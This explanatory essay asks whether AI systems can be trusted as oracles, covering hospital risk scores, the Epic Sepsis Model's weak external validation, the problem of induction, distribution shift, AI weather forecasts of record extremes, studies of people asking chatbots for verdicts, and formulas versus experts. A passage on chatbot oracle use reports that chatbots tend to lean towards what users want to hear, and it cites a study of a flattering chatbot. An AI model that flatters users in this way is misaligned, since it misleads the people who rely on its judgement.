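# Can AI systems be trusted as oracles? Relying on machine judgement drawn from patterns in data

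## What does it mean to treat an AI system as an oracle?

In the ancient world, an oracle was a source that people consulted for answers they could not work out or check themselves. Writers on artificial intelligence have borrowed the word for a way of using AI systems. Oracle use means treating a system's answer as settling a question, without forming or testing a judgement of one's own. Predictive models and large language models are both easy to use this way. A predictive model estimates an unknown outcome, such as whether a borrower will default, from patterns in recorded cases. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns from very large amounts of text, and then from feedback, to produce answers in ordinary language.

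Hospitals now use predictive models routinely. In 2024, 71% of US hospitals reported using them with their electronic records, up from 66% the year before, most commonly to predict inpatients' risks, according to ASTP (2025), the technology-policy office of the US health department. Stanford Hospital used the Epic Deterioration Index, a formula that turns 31 measures from a patient's record into a score between 0 and 100 and recalculates it every fifteen minutes. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) evaluates an alert sent to the patient's nurse and physician when the score reached 65. The two were then to meet for a short structured discussion, with a checklist of reasons why the patient might be getting worse. The alert required no particular treatment. The researchers compared patients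 just above the cut-off with patients just below it, who should otherwise be alike. They estimated that the intervention cut emergency calls, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests by about 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1), but found no significant fall in deaths. Because they measured the effect of the alert and discussion together, the result doesn't show how much the score contributed.

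A person might also ask a chatbot whether to leave a job. Such questions are common. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that people sought personal guidance in about 6% of sampled conversations with the company's chatbot, and that 26% of those conversations concerned work and careers. The data are Anthropic's own, and its own model classified the conversations. The person gets a fluent answer of a paragraph or two, tailored to the details in the question. The chatbot has only that person's account of the job, no cut-off separates serious cases from mild ones, and no colleague has to come and discuss the case. At Stanford, two trained people still had to work out what was wrong with the patient, whereas the person asking about the job may close the window and regard the matter as settled.

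### How the systems arrive at an answer

The idea behind predictive models is old. The machine learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) starts with the astronomer Edmund Halley, who in 1693 used birth and death records from Breslau, now Wrocław, to make a table of how many people were alive at each age. The table has 445 people aged 40 and 436 aged 41. If the town's population holds steady, the chance that a 40-year-old dies within the year is 9 in 445, or about 2%. Halley could work this out without knowing what any of them would die of.

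A present-day model does much the same with more columns of data. Hardt and Recht's teaching example is guessing the sex of an abalone, a sea snail, from the number of rings on its shell. The best rule is to guess whichever sex is more common among the recorded abalones with that number of rings, which gives "male" up to eight rings and "female" from nine. It makes many mistakes because rings carry little information about sex. Fitting a model, or training it, means having a program search for a rule like this that makes few errors on the recorded cases, usually using many attributes at once. A rule can look good on the cases used to fit it by matching chance patterns in them, so developers set some recorded cases aside and count the errors on those instead. This test assumes that new cases will come from the same process as the old ones.

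A large language model also starts out as a prediction program. Its developers get the right answers from the data itself, an approach Hardt and Recht call self-supervision. The program predicts the next word of a passage, the training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers to make the actual word more likely, and this repeats over an enormous body of text. The resulting model can continue a text plausibly but may not answer questions well, so the developers train it further on feedback about its replies. Anthropic, for example, describes having Claude write two replies to an invented relationship problem while a separate copy of Claude grades how well they follow the company's written principles. When someone asks a question, the model builds its reply piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of the question and the reply so far. Unless it uses a search tool, it doesn't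 look up records of people who quit their jobs and how they fared five years later, though it may still have picked up a great deal of sensible advice.

People who evaluate predictive models rely on two measures that are easy to confuse, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches the observed frequency. If a model gives each of 100 patients a 20% risk of deteriorating and 20 of them do, it is well calibrated at that level; if 40 do, it has understated the risk by half. Discrimination is how well the model ranks cases. It is usually measured by the AUC, the chance that a random case with the outcome scores higher than a random case without it. Suppose two patients who deteriorated had scores of 70 and 40, and two who stayed stable had scores of 50 and 20. The deteriorating patient has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs,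 so the AUC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

A model can rank patients well but be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. Halving a set of accurate risk estimates would leave the ranking unchanged but make the estimates wrong. Giving every patient the ward's average risk would be perfectly calibrated but useless for ranking. At Stanford, a score of 65 did not mean a 65% risk. Gallo and colleagues report that, at that cut-off, about one in five flagged patients went on to need escalated care within the prediction period, and the score flagged about one in five of all the patients who did (precision and recall of 20%). A nurse who took each alert to mean "this patient is about to deteriorate" would have been wrong about four times out of five, but the alert could still be a useful reason to check on the patient. Nobody can calculate either measure for the question about the job, because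 there is no record of the right answers.

### Four claims inside one

Halley's table also shows the steps between data and a decision. King William III was selling life annuities to pay for a war, at fourteen times the yearly payment whatever the buyer's age, which was too cheap for the young and too expensive for the old. The parish records were the data, the numbers alive at each age were the pattern, and the 2% for a 40-year-old is a prediction. Halley used predictions like it to work out what an annuity ought to cost, which amounts to a recommendation. The Crown still had to decide whether to raise money this way and whether the war was worth it, and the Breslau registers contained nothing relevant to either question.

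When someone credits an AI system with identifying the right path, they treat these steps as one and make at least four claims at once.

One assumption is that the pattern will continue to hold in new cases. Breslau's death rates had to hold for English annuity buyers. The deterioration score came from an outside vendor, and Stanford checked it against 6,232 of its own patients before using it.

Another is that someone knows the system is reliable. Reliability is how often a system is right on a stated kind of question under stated conditions, and a system can be reliable without anyone knowing it. Trust is warranted only when there are good enough grounds for it, whether or not the answer turns out to be right. In practice, the grounds are often incomplete. Most US hospitals told ASTP that they had evaluated predictive models for accuracy and bias, but fewer had done so for all or most of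 the models they used.

The prediction also has to be relevant to the action. A patient's risk of deteriorating is different from the effect of giving that patient a particular drug. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) explains that if a decision affects the outcome, an algorithm that learned from outcomes under past decisions cannot reliably estimate what a new decision would bring about. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that developers nonetheless build many automated decision systems to solve prediction problems. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) list the gap between prediction and intervention first among the recurring flaws in such systems, and they would presume each one illegitimate until its developer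 shows how it avoids the flaws. But they are criticizing automated decision-making, so much of their criticism does not apply to a score that only calls two people to a bedside.

Finally, the goal has to be right. Stanford exempted patients whose care aimed only at comfort. The score may have been just as accurate for them, but rushing them to intensive care was not the goal of their care. Developers also sometimes settle for predicting what has been recorded. *A Validity Perspective* gives the example of courts deciding whom to release before trial. They want to know who will commit a crime, but the records show who was arrested, so a model trained on them predicts arrests. Child welfare offices may care about both immediate danger and long-term neglect, while the model tracks only one of these. People choose these targets, and the choice is rarely mechanical. An ethnographic study by Passi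 and Barocas, summarised in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), found that data scientists use judgement and negotiation to translate an organisation's aims into something a model can predict.

In the job case too, one of these claims can be true without the others. Suppose the chatbot answers that people with the asker's skills usually find new work within three months. Even if this is true and remains true, and the asker has checked it against labour statistics, it doesn't settle whether quitting is better than asking for a transfer, or whether income should matter more to her than free time, which is a question of value.

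### Believing, acting and delegating

Relying on a system means acting on its output or forming a belief based on it, and a person can do one without the other. A physician and a nurse can each rely on a patient's risk score in one of these ways without treating it as an oracle. The physician may fully believe that the patient is likely to get worse but change nothing, because the team is already doing all it can. The nurse may think an alert is probably false but start a discussion about the patient anyway, because it takes a few minutes and a missed case could be a disaster.

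Delegation goes further, because the system triggers an action before anyone has judged the individual case. Samsung Medical Center in Seoul connected a warning score directly to its emergency team, so that a bad enough score summoned the team without anyone deciding to call. *Automated alert and activation of medical emergency team using early warning score* reports that the time between a patient's first abnormal signs and the call fell significantly, and that outcomes on the general ward improved. Delegating a decision like this one is defensible because the hospital can test the rule beforehand on many patients, delay does harm, and a needless visit from the team is a comparatively minor problem. People have to exercise their judgement when they adopt the rule, since they no longer do so at each bedside. The delegation amounts to oracle use if they adopted the rule without exercising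 that judgement.

With chatbots, the more common worry is about belief. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) uses the term "belief offloading" for cases where people let an AI system form and uphold their beliefs for them, which affects how they behave and what else they believe. Someone who asks a chatbot whether her manager treated her unfairly, and accepts its answer, has not yet decided to do anything, but that answer may largely determine what she later decides about the job.

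### Chatbots as oracles on personal questions

*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how often people use chatbots this way. It covers only one kind of oracle use, in which people turn to language models as authorities on subjective personal questions.

Cheng and colleagues compare chatbots somewhat unfavourably with older oracles. Delphi was hard to reach and its answers were ambiguous, so people who consulted it had to frame their question carefully and then work out what the answer meant. On this account, most of the benefit came from that work. Coin flips can help in a similar way. In experiments that Cheng and colleagues cite, people's feelings about how the coin landed reflected what they had already preferred. A chatbot is available at any hour and gives specific, confident answers. When a question leaves something out, the chatbot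 tends to fill the gap instead of asking. It may also lean towards what the user seems to want to hear, which a coin cannot do. But a coin carries no information about the question, and everybody knows it. *AI as an Epistemic Technology* argues that AI systems are first and foremost technologies for inquiry, which work on data through prediction and analysis. Someone who consults one therefore has at least some reason to expect to learn something.

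To measure oracle use, Cheng and colleagues sorted requests by what the user asks the model to provide. For each of four tasks, they defined one role in which the model makes the judgement and another in which it provides material for the user to make their own.

| Task | Oracle role | Non-oracle counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | Interpreter: does this text mean she is upset? | Contextualizer: what are some ways to read this text? |
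| Judging what is right or reasonable | Evaluator: am I unreasonable to set this boundary? | Deliberator: how might different people see this boundary? |
| Choosing an action | Decision-maker: what should my fitness goals be? | Strategist: how could I go about finding fitness goals? |
| Acting, by writing | Ghost-writer: write a text telling her I can't come | Editor: make my draft warmer but still firm |

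The last row fits the metaphor least well. Someone who wants a message cancelling dinner has usually decided to cancel and leaves only the wording to the machine.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, classified the messages. Two human annotators checked 219 of its labels and agreed with it about as well as they agreed with each other (a Cohen's kappa of roughly 0.65 to 0.71, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). That is respectable for a choice among nine categories, but it also means careful readers often disagree about which role a message belongs to.

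The researchers first applied the scheme to some 68,000 prompts from two public collections: WildChat, which holds conversations with ChatGPT from February 2023 to May 2024, and ThoughtTrace, a smaller set from 2026. Only 18% of prompts in WildChat and 38% in ThoughtTrace were personal questions that fell under any of the eight roles. When people wanted to understand someone or judge something, they treated the AI as an oracle, asking for the verdict itself, more than 90% of the time. When they were choosing what to do, they did so about 45% of the time. In WildChat, the Interpreter and Evaluator shares rose over time and the Strategist share fell. ThoughtTrace covers a single period, so the evidence for the rise in these collections comes from WildChat alone, which over-represents heavy users and stops in mid-2024. When the researchers counted all prompts, not just personal ones, only the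 Interpreter increase remained significant.

They therefore also asked people to donate their own chat histories. Fifty-two people donated about 140,000 messages, sent between December 2022 and August 2026. The oracle share of their personal questions rose steadily (a correlation with time of 0.80), and requests for interpretations and for decisions both grew. Oracle requests also rose as a share of all messages, from 7.3% in the earliest three months to 13.0% in the latest, but that trend is not statistically significant. The earliest period has only 82 messages from three people, compared with 23,714 from all 52 in the latest. The models also changed a good deal over those years, so even a reliable trend would not show that people had become more inclined to defer.

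Before seeing any analysis, only 12 of the 52 donors correctly named the role they used most. Decision-maker ranked fourth in the self-reports but first in the data, while Deliberator ranked second in the self-reports but second to last in the data. Part of this gap may come from the survey's wording, since "Help me think through possible options" is more comfortable to choose than "Decide what I should do". But 51 of the 52 accepted the analysis as accurate, and about two thirds expressed surprise. One asked, "Am I taking away my own autonomy and giving it to ChatGPT?" Twenty-three said they used AI more than they would like, and 25 said the amount was about right.

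All of these figures describe how people word their requests. Cheng and colleagues say they did not observe what anyone did with the answers, and a person can ask for a verdict in order to argue with it. In Anthropic's data, 22% of people mentioned also seeking support elsewhere, including from family, friends and professionals.

To study causes, the team ran one experiment and reanalysed another. In their own experiment, 520 people discussed a decision they were unsure about, either with an AI system or with a language model that they were led to believe was another participant. Oracle requests made up 20.0% of messages to the acknowledged AI and 11.1% of messages to the supposed human. The first messages, written before the partner had replied, did not differ significantly (29.7% against 26.4%), so the style of the replies may have prompted the later requests, rather than people simply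 expecting more authority from a machine. People who sent at least one oracle request also moved further from their initial leaning, perhaps because they were more open to persuasion from the start.

The other study followed 1,015 people for three weeks as they talked with a chatbot that flattered them, one that challenged them, or a balanced one. Oracle requests made up 5.4% of messages with the flattering chatbot and 5.5% with the challenging one, compared with 4.4% with the balanced one. Because people were randomly assigned to the chatbots, this is better evidence that a model's behaviour affects how people ask, although the difference is about one message in a hundred.

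Developers can change how often a model gives ready-made verdicts. Cheng and colleagues found that models gave fewer of them when the prompt said that the user wanted to figure the matter out alone, and further training of smaller models had a similar effect. They showed about 200 people pairs of replies, one from an original model and one from its retrained version. People picked the retrained version 46% of the time when asked simply which they preferred, and 53% of the time when asked which they would prefer if they wanted to reason about the situation themselves. The margins are small, but they suggest that training on users' immediate preferences will make a model somewhat more inclined to settle the question for them.

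## Why should a pattern found in past data hold in the next case?

Breslau's parish registers could not show that English annuity buyers would die at the rates Halley had found. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume described the general difficulty, which philosophers call the problem of induction. Anyone who argues from past cases to the next one assumes that the future will resemble the past. Logic does not guarantee this, because we can suppose without contradiction that bread will stop nourishing people tomorrow. Experience cannot guarantee it either, since the argument that the future will resemble the past because it always has relies on the same assumption. Hume thought that habit leads people to expect bread to nourish them, and that no argument could do so. He did not want them to stop expecting it.

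### The no-free-lunch theorems

In the 1990s David Wolpert and others proved the no-free-lunch theorems, which look like Hume's problem restated for computers. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain them with an example about oatmeal. On each of three mornings, someone predicts whether the oatmeal will be tasty, going only by the mornings before. There are eight possible histories, such as tasty twice and then not. Always predicting "tasty" leads to no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last, so the average error is one half. Predicting whatever happened yesterday gives the same tally, as does predicting the opposite of yesterday or using any other of the 128 possible methods. No method of learning from data beats any other, or beats guessing, when the results are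 averaged over every way the world could go.

The same holds for rules that sort cases by their attributes. Suppose a bowl of food can be hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl. Someone has tried six kinds and disliked them all. Each of the two untried kinds could be good or bad, so there are four possibilities, and all four fit the bowls already tasted. Whatever a program predicts for the last two kinds, it will be right about both in one possibility, wrong about both in another, and right about only one in the other two.

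Developers often choose between programs by cross-validation, in which they repeatedly set part of the data aside and keep the program that does best on it. Wolpert concluded that all learning methods are equivalent. Oddly, his conclusion implies that anti-cross-validation, which would keep the program that does worst, is just as justified.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that the averaging gives every history the same weight. If all eight histories are equally likely, each morning's oatmeal is a coin toss, and two tasty breakfasts are no evidence about the third. Weighting the histories equally therefore amounts to assuming that nobody can learn anything, so it is unsurprising that no method can learn under that assumption. The theorems still support a weaker claim, that any program that goes from data to predictions must favour some ways of continuing the data over others. Researchers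 call this preference the program's inductive bias.

On their account, this bias is explicit in many standard methods. The user supplies the data and a class of candidate rules, such as all straight-line relationships between age and the chance of dying, and the method searches that class. Mathematicians can then prove that, if the class is not too rich and the data are plentiful, the rule with the fewest errors on the recorded cases will do about as well on new cases from the same source as the best rule in the class. There is no such guarantee for the rule with the most errors, so one can prefer cross-validation to its opposite without first proving that induction works in our world.

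The reply does not prove that the class contains a good rule. If every candidate is poor, the guarantee is only that the selected rule will be nearly as good as the best of them. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) accepts that the justification is relative to the chosen class, and that there is no absolute justification for choosing that class. The reasons for choosing it have to come from knowledge of the subject. Halley's table, for example, assumes that the chance of dying depends on age and changes fairly smoothly from one year to the next. People have good reasons to believe this from observing how humans age, and no theorem about learning could have supplied those reasons.

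### What a held-out test guarantees

A developer can estimate a program's accuracy from cases set aside for testing, without assuming anything about the class of rules. Suppose a finished program gets 900 of 1,000 held-out cases right. Hoeffding's inequality, which Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, limits how far this measured accuracy is likely to be from the true accuracy. With n test cases, the chance that the two differ by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). Setting this bound to 5% and n to 1,000 gives ε ≈ 0.043, so the developer can be 95% confident that the true accuracy is within about 4.3 percentage points of the measured 90%. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases, and narrowing it to one point takes about 18,400.

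The inequality holds however the program works, which makes testing useful for programs that nobody fully understands. But it requires that the test cases and the new cases come independently from the same source, and that nobody used the test cases to build or choose the program. If a developer tries 100 programs on the same 1,000 cases and keeps the best, the margin for that program widens to about 6.4 points.

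Ordinary deployments often break these conditions. A bank may test a program on loans from good years and then use it in a recession. A hospital may buy a program that its vendor tested on other hospitals' patients. Liu and colleagues point out that developers usually build automated decision systems for a different population, task or setting from the one where an organisation uses them, so many practitioners cannot rely on the vendor's performance figures. Acting on predictions can also change which cases come next. Nor are cases always independent. If a hospital scores the same patient every fifteen minutes, a thousand of those scores contain much less information than scores for a thousand different patients.

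Even when the conditions hold, the guarantee covers only average accuracy. If 10 of the 1,000 test cases are of some rare kind, the program can get all ten wrong and still be 99% accurate. The no-free-lunch theorems still matter here because Wolpert counted errors only on cases absent from the training data, whereas most learning theory counts errors on all cases from the source, including familiar ones. A program can therefore have a good average but no skill on unfamiliar cases.

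A narrower version of Hume's question is whether next year's patients will come from the same population as last year's. No test on last year's patients can settle that. But a hospital can investigate it, unlike the question of whether nature is uniform, by looking at who its patients are and what has changed.

### Shift, shortcuts and underspecification

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a program was trained or tested on and those it is now used on. The change can be as simple as a condition becoming rarer. Suppose a program flags 80% of patients who have a disease and 10% of those who don't. On a ward where 100 patients in 1,000 have the disease, it flags 80 of them and 90 healthy patients, so nearly half of its alerts are right. If only 10 in 1,000 have the disease, it flags 8 of them and 99 healthy patients, so about one alert in 13 is right. The program distinguishes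 sick patients from healthy ones as well as before, but a nurse who learned to trust its alerts on the first ward would trust them far too much on the second. Shift is harder to notice when the patients look the same but a symptom's meaning has changed, for instance because a new treatment has made it less dangerous.

In shortcut learning, a program relies on a cue that merely accompanied the right answer in its data. For example, a hospital might X-ray its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine that leaves a recognisable mark on the image. A program trained there to detect pneumonia could do well by looking for the mark. Held-out images from the same hospital carry the same marks, so the shortcut would also work in testing. It would stop working at a hospital that uses the portable machine for everybody, because the mark would no longer distinguish the sickest patients.

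Underspecification means that the data do not determine which rule the program ends up with. In the oatmeal example, four different rules fit all six bowls. Similarly, two training runs that differ only in their random starting numbers can produce programs that have the same test score but behave differently on an unusual group of patients. A developer who looks only at the score has no reason to prefer one program to the other and may not know that they differ. Collecting more familiar cases does not help much. The developer has to test on the kinds of case where the programs could disagree.

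### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, the company behind Stanford's deterioration score, released a separate program called the Epic Sepsis Model, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan then tested the program on 38,455 hospitalisations there between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis, and found an AUC of 0.63. At the threshold they examined, the program flagged 18% of all hospitalised patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only about 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Of the 2,552 sepsis cases, the program flagged just 183 in which clinicians had not given antibiotics in time, so it seldom helped staff find sepsis they had missed.

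In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh attributes the gap mainly to what the developers had trained the program to predict. They identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab work. The program thus learned to predict which cases clinicians would recognise as sepsis, and when. The Michigan team used a stricter definition and excluded scores generated after a clinician had intervened. Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong by its own definition.

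In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) name another possible reason, that the program used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the order is an excellent clue in old records but nearly worthless as an early warning. This fits the definition of a shortcut, though Wong and colleagues do not call it one.

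The program's performance also varied widely between hospitals. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, it did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients who had several conditions at once, and more cancer patients. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* pooled three studies covering 922,754 cases and found an AUC of 0.65. The heterogeneity index was 99.7%, meaning chance explains almost none of the variation between results. A hospital therefore could not use the pooled figure, let alone Epic's, to predict how well the program would perform there.

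Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems that were already using it. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, while the original version, running in the background on the same patients, reached 0.65 to 0.84. This is a large improvement, but sites still differ. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would need to set the alert at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37. Between 13% and 26% of the patients flagged at these thresholds had sepsis. All four systems had adjusted the program before using it, so the study did not measure how an unadjusted copy would perform. Epic reported in August 2025 that 95 healthcare organisations, with 731 hospitals, used the second version, and that more than 100 organisations still used the original.

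### Forecasting weather that has never happened

Weather forecasters find out within days whether they were right, so they can study how forecasts perform at the edge of the data on a scale that hospitals cannot. A physics-based forecast solves equations for the motion of the atmosphere, and those equations apply at record temperatures as much as at ordinary ones. An AI weather model learns patterns from a few decades of past weather, so record-breaking heat is a natural test of whether those patterns hold outside the range of the data.

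*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares three AI models with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. For each land grid point and calendar month, Zhang and colleagues took the most extreme values from 1979 to 2017 and collected every case in 2020 that went beyond them, including 162,751 heat records. One heatwave can break records at many neighbouring points, so there were far fewer separate events. Across all cases, not just records, the AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES. On records of heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors almost regardless of how far ahead the forecast was made. The AI models' errors also grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken, as if their forecasts had a soft ceiling.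 Zhang and colleagues concluded that these models have a structural problem with extrapolation, or going beyond the range of their data.

Other researchers dispute that conclusion because each AI model in the comparison gave a single number and was trained to bring it close to the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow is equally likely to reach 38°C or 42°C, and the local record is 41°C. The best forecast of the average is 40°C, which is two degrees too low if the temperature reaches 42°C. If only the record-breaking days are scored, this forecast will be too low on every one of them. HRES instead follows one physically possible course of the weather, so it may well forecast 42°C. Scoring only the days that turned out extreme also favours a forecast that predicts extremes too often, because its false alarms fall on days that aren't scored. Zhang and colleagues addressed this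 second problem by adding checks that count false alarms, and HRES still came out ahead.

Ensembles avoid the difficulty with averages. An ensemble is a set of forecasts for the same day, and the share of them that break the record gives a probability that it will fall. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes*, compared two AI ensembles' forecasts for 2022 with those of the European Centre's physics-based ensemble. Depending on how far ahead the forecasts were made, 39–45% of the heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% and 11–21% for the two AI ensembles. Records also occurred about 1.5 times as often as the physics-based probabilities implied, while the AI probabilities were close to the observed frequency.

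Wessel and colleagues also tested a version of the physics-based ensemble with a standard statistical correction. Three days ahead, this version beat the raw ensemble by 14% on overall temperature accuracy, while WeatherGen, one of the AI ensembles, beat it by 17%. On the probability of a record, the corrected version's gain was again 14%, but WeatherGen's was 21%. Two systems with similar overall accuracy can therefore differ noticeably in forecasting records, when people most need a warning.

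One weakness is that Wessel and colleagues counted records against the years up to 2017. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) reports that WeatherNext 2, the other AI system in that comparison, had trained on data through 2021, so some of its "records" may have had precedents in training. Van Velthoven and colleagues instead started from the records up to 2021 and tested four AI ensembles on events that exceeded them by progressively larger margins. The AI ensembles beat the physics-based ensemble on heat and cold at almost every margin. For wind, their advantage shrank as the records became more extreme and the forecasts reached further ahead.

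The result also depends on which record of the weather researchers treat as the truth. Wessel and colleagues compared two standard reconstructions of the weather in 2022. One contains 622,799 heat records and the other 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. The two AI ensembles clearly beat the physics-based one when judged against the second reconstruction, but results against the first were mixed. The AI ensembles also did better at 5,778 weather stations, although about half of the records there were hotter than anything in those ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based one. Zhang also co-authored *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which examines single-number forecasts and finds that the ranking changes with the scoring method. HRES tends to win when only observed extremes count. The AI models generally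 do better on scores that also penalise false alarms, but they predict extremes too rarely.

Taken together, these studies no longer support a general claim that AI weather models fail beyond the historical record, and for heat the better evidence suggests that they do not. This may be because weather that breaks a record in one place is not always new to the model. Zhang and colleagues mention that one AI model predicted Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024 well, perhaps because similar weather had occurred in other regions. If so, the forecast relied on the atmosphere behaving alike in different places, which meteorologists have good independent reasons to believe. Wessel and colleagues caution that they studied only temperature in a single year, and that their results do not rule out limits to extrapolation.

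### Language models and familiar questions

With large language models, it is hard even to say what the "same source" would be. Developers report their models' scores on sets of test questions, many of them public, and the questions and their answers may also appear in the training text. Any question that does is no longer held out. Suppose a model has seen 300 of 1,000 test questions and gets all of them right, and answers 60% of the other 700 correctly. It scores 72% on the test but would score 60% on new questions. The 4.3-point margin from Hoeffding's inequality does not apply here, because including questions the model has already seen violates the inequality's conditions.

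Researchers can test whether a model relies on shortcuts by writing new questions after its training has ended, or by changing the names and numbers in old ones. Someone who understands how to split a restaurant bill among four people can also split it among seven. If a model's score falls after such a change, it was probably relying on remembered answers or familiar wording. Zhang and colleagues list language models among the systems that researchers have found to have difficulty with cases unlike their training data. The size of this difficulty varies by model and task, so a drop measured in one model may not be the same in its successors.

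Even if every question on a test were new, the score would only measure how well a system answers questions of that kind. If a chatbot does well on new problems in employment law, someone wondering whether to leave her job has some reason to trust what it tells her about notice periods. But the score doesn't measure how well it can judge whether she would be happier elsewhere.

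## Where do such systems judge better than people, and where do they not?

A program that is often wrong may still be the better choice if the person who would otherwise decide is wrong more often. The best evidence for trusting a formula comes from psychologists, who were comparing formulas with experts long before machine learning.

### Formulas against experts

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl, a psychologist who also treated patients, compared two ways of making predictions about people. Both start from facts about a person, such as test results and life history. In the clinical method, an expert considers the facts and makes a judgement, perhaps after talking to colleagues. In the statistical or mechanical method, a fixed formula or table turns the facts into a prediction. Meehl found about twenty studies that had tried both methods, on questions such as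 which parolees would reoffend. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour that compared experts' predictions with mechanical ones. The mechanical method was about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, it did substantially better in 33–47% of the studies, and the experts did substantially better in 6–16%. In about half, the two were roughly equal. The pattern held regardless of the experts' experience, and experts did relatively worse when they also had information from an interview. A 10% advantage is modest, but the formula is preferable even when the two are equally accurate, because it costs almost nothing to run.

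Even simple formulas can predict better than people. In *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes discusses a study in which judges at the University of Illinois predicted graduate students' grades from ten facts about each student, including test scores and peer ratings. The judges' predictions had a correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Putting the ten facts on a common scale and adding them up with equal weights gave 0.60. Weights fitted to students' actual grades did slightly worse on new students, at 0.57, because weights fitted to a small group partly reflect chance.

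The same data help to explain why the judges lost. Researchers fitted another formula to the judges' own predictions, so it weighted the ten facts roughly as they did but applied those weights the same way every time. It reached 0.50. People judge the same case differently when they are tired or have just seen an unusual one, and this inconsistency makes their predictions worse. The judges' weights don't seem to have helped either, since random weights with the correct signs reached 0.51. Even so, the formulas depended on people, who chose the ten facts and knew that a high test score should count in a student's favour. People are generally good at gathering relevant information but worse at combining it.

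Meehl also described a case in which a person should overrule the formula. A formula might predict from a professor's habits that he will almost certainly go to the cinema on Friday, but someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. The formula doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare to show up in the data. Someone asking a chatbot whether to leave her job may also know something decisive, such as that her manager is about to retire, and not think to mention it.

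People see broken legs too often, treating ordinary cases as exceptions to the formula. Suppose a formula is right in 75 of 100 cases, and an expert reverses its prediction in 20 of them because they seem special. If the formula is as accurate in those 20 as elsewhere, the reversals turn 15 correct predictions into errors and fix only five, so the number of correct predictions falls from 75 to 65. Overruling a yes-or-no prediction helps only if the formula is wrong more than half the time in the cases the expert picks out. A broken leg easily meets that condition, but a vague impression that a patient is motivated probably doesn't. Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, attribute the few studies in which experts did better partly to chance and partly to the experts having more information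 than the formula.

### Bail decisions in New York

The older studies mostly used short formulas and small samples. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared judges with a machine learning model, using several hundred thousand New York City arrests from 2008 to 2013. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The model predicted failure to appear in court, because that was the only legal basis for these decisions in the city, according to a US government digest of the study (Bureau of Justice Assistance, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*).

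Judges made some large mistakes. They released 48.5% of the 1% of defendants whom the program rated riskiest. Of those released, 56.3% failed to appear in court and 62.7% were arrested again.

Estimating what would have happened if the program had made all the decisions is harder. A defendant in jail can't miss a court date, so the records contain outcomes only for people whom judges released. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem. Released and jailed defendants may differ in ways that the files don't show. For example, judges might release young defendants only when relatives come to court to vouch for them. If the files don't mention relatives, a program will learn that young defendants are safe, and it will recommend releasing even those whom the judges had good reason to hold.

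Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by comparing lenient and strict judges. New York's courts assign cases to judges more or less by chance, so both kinds of judge see similar defendants. Say a lenient judge releases 80 of every 100 and a strict judge releases 70. The outcomes for all 80 are on record, so the researchers don't have to guess how anyone in jail would have behaved. They can have the program pick the ten riskiest, treat those ten as jailed, and compare the remaining 70 with the 70 whom the strict judge released. Stricter judges drew their extra detainees from across the whole range of predicted risk. If they had chosen by predicted risk, they could have achieved the same reduction in crime with 48.2% as many extra detentions, or a 75.8% larger reduction with the same number.

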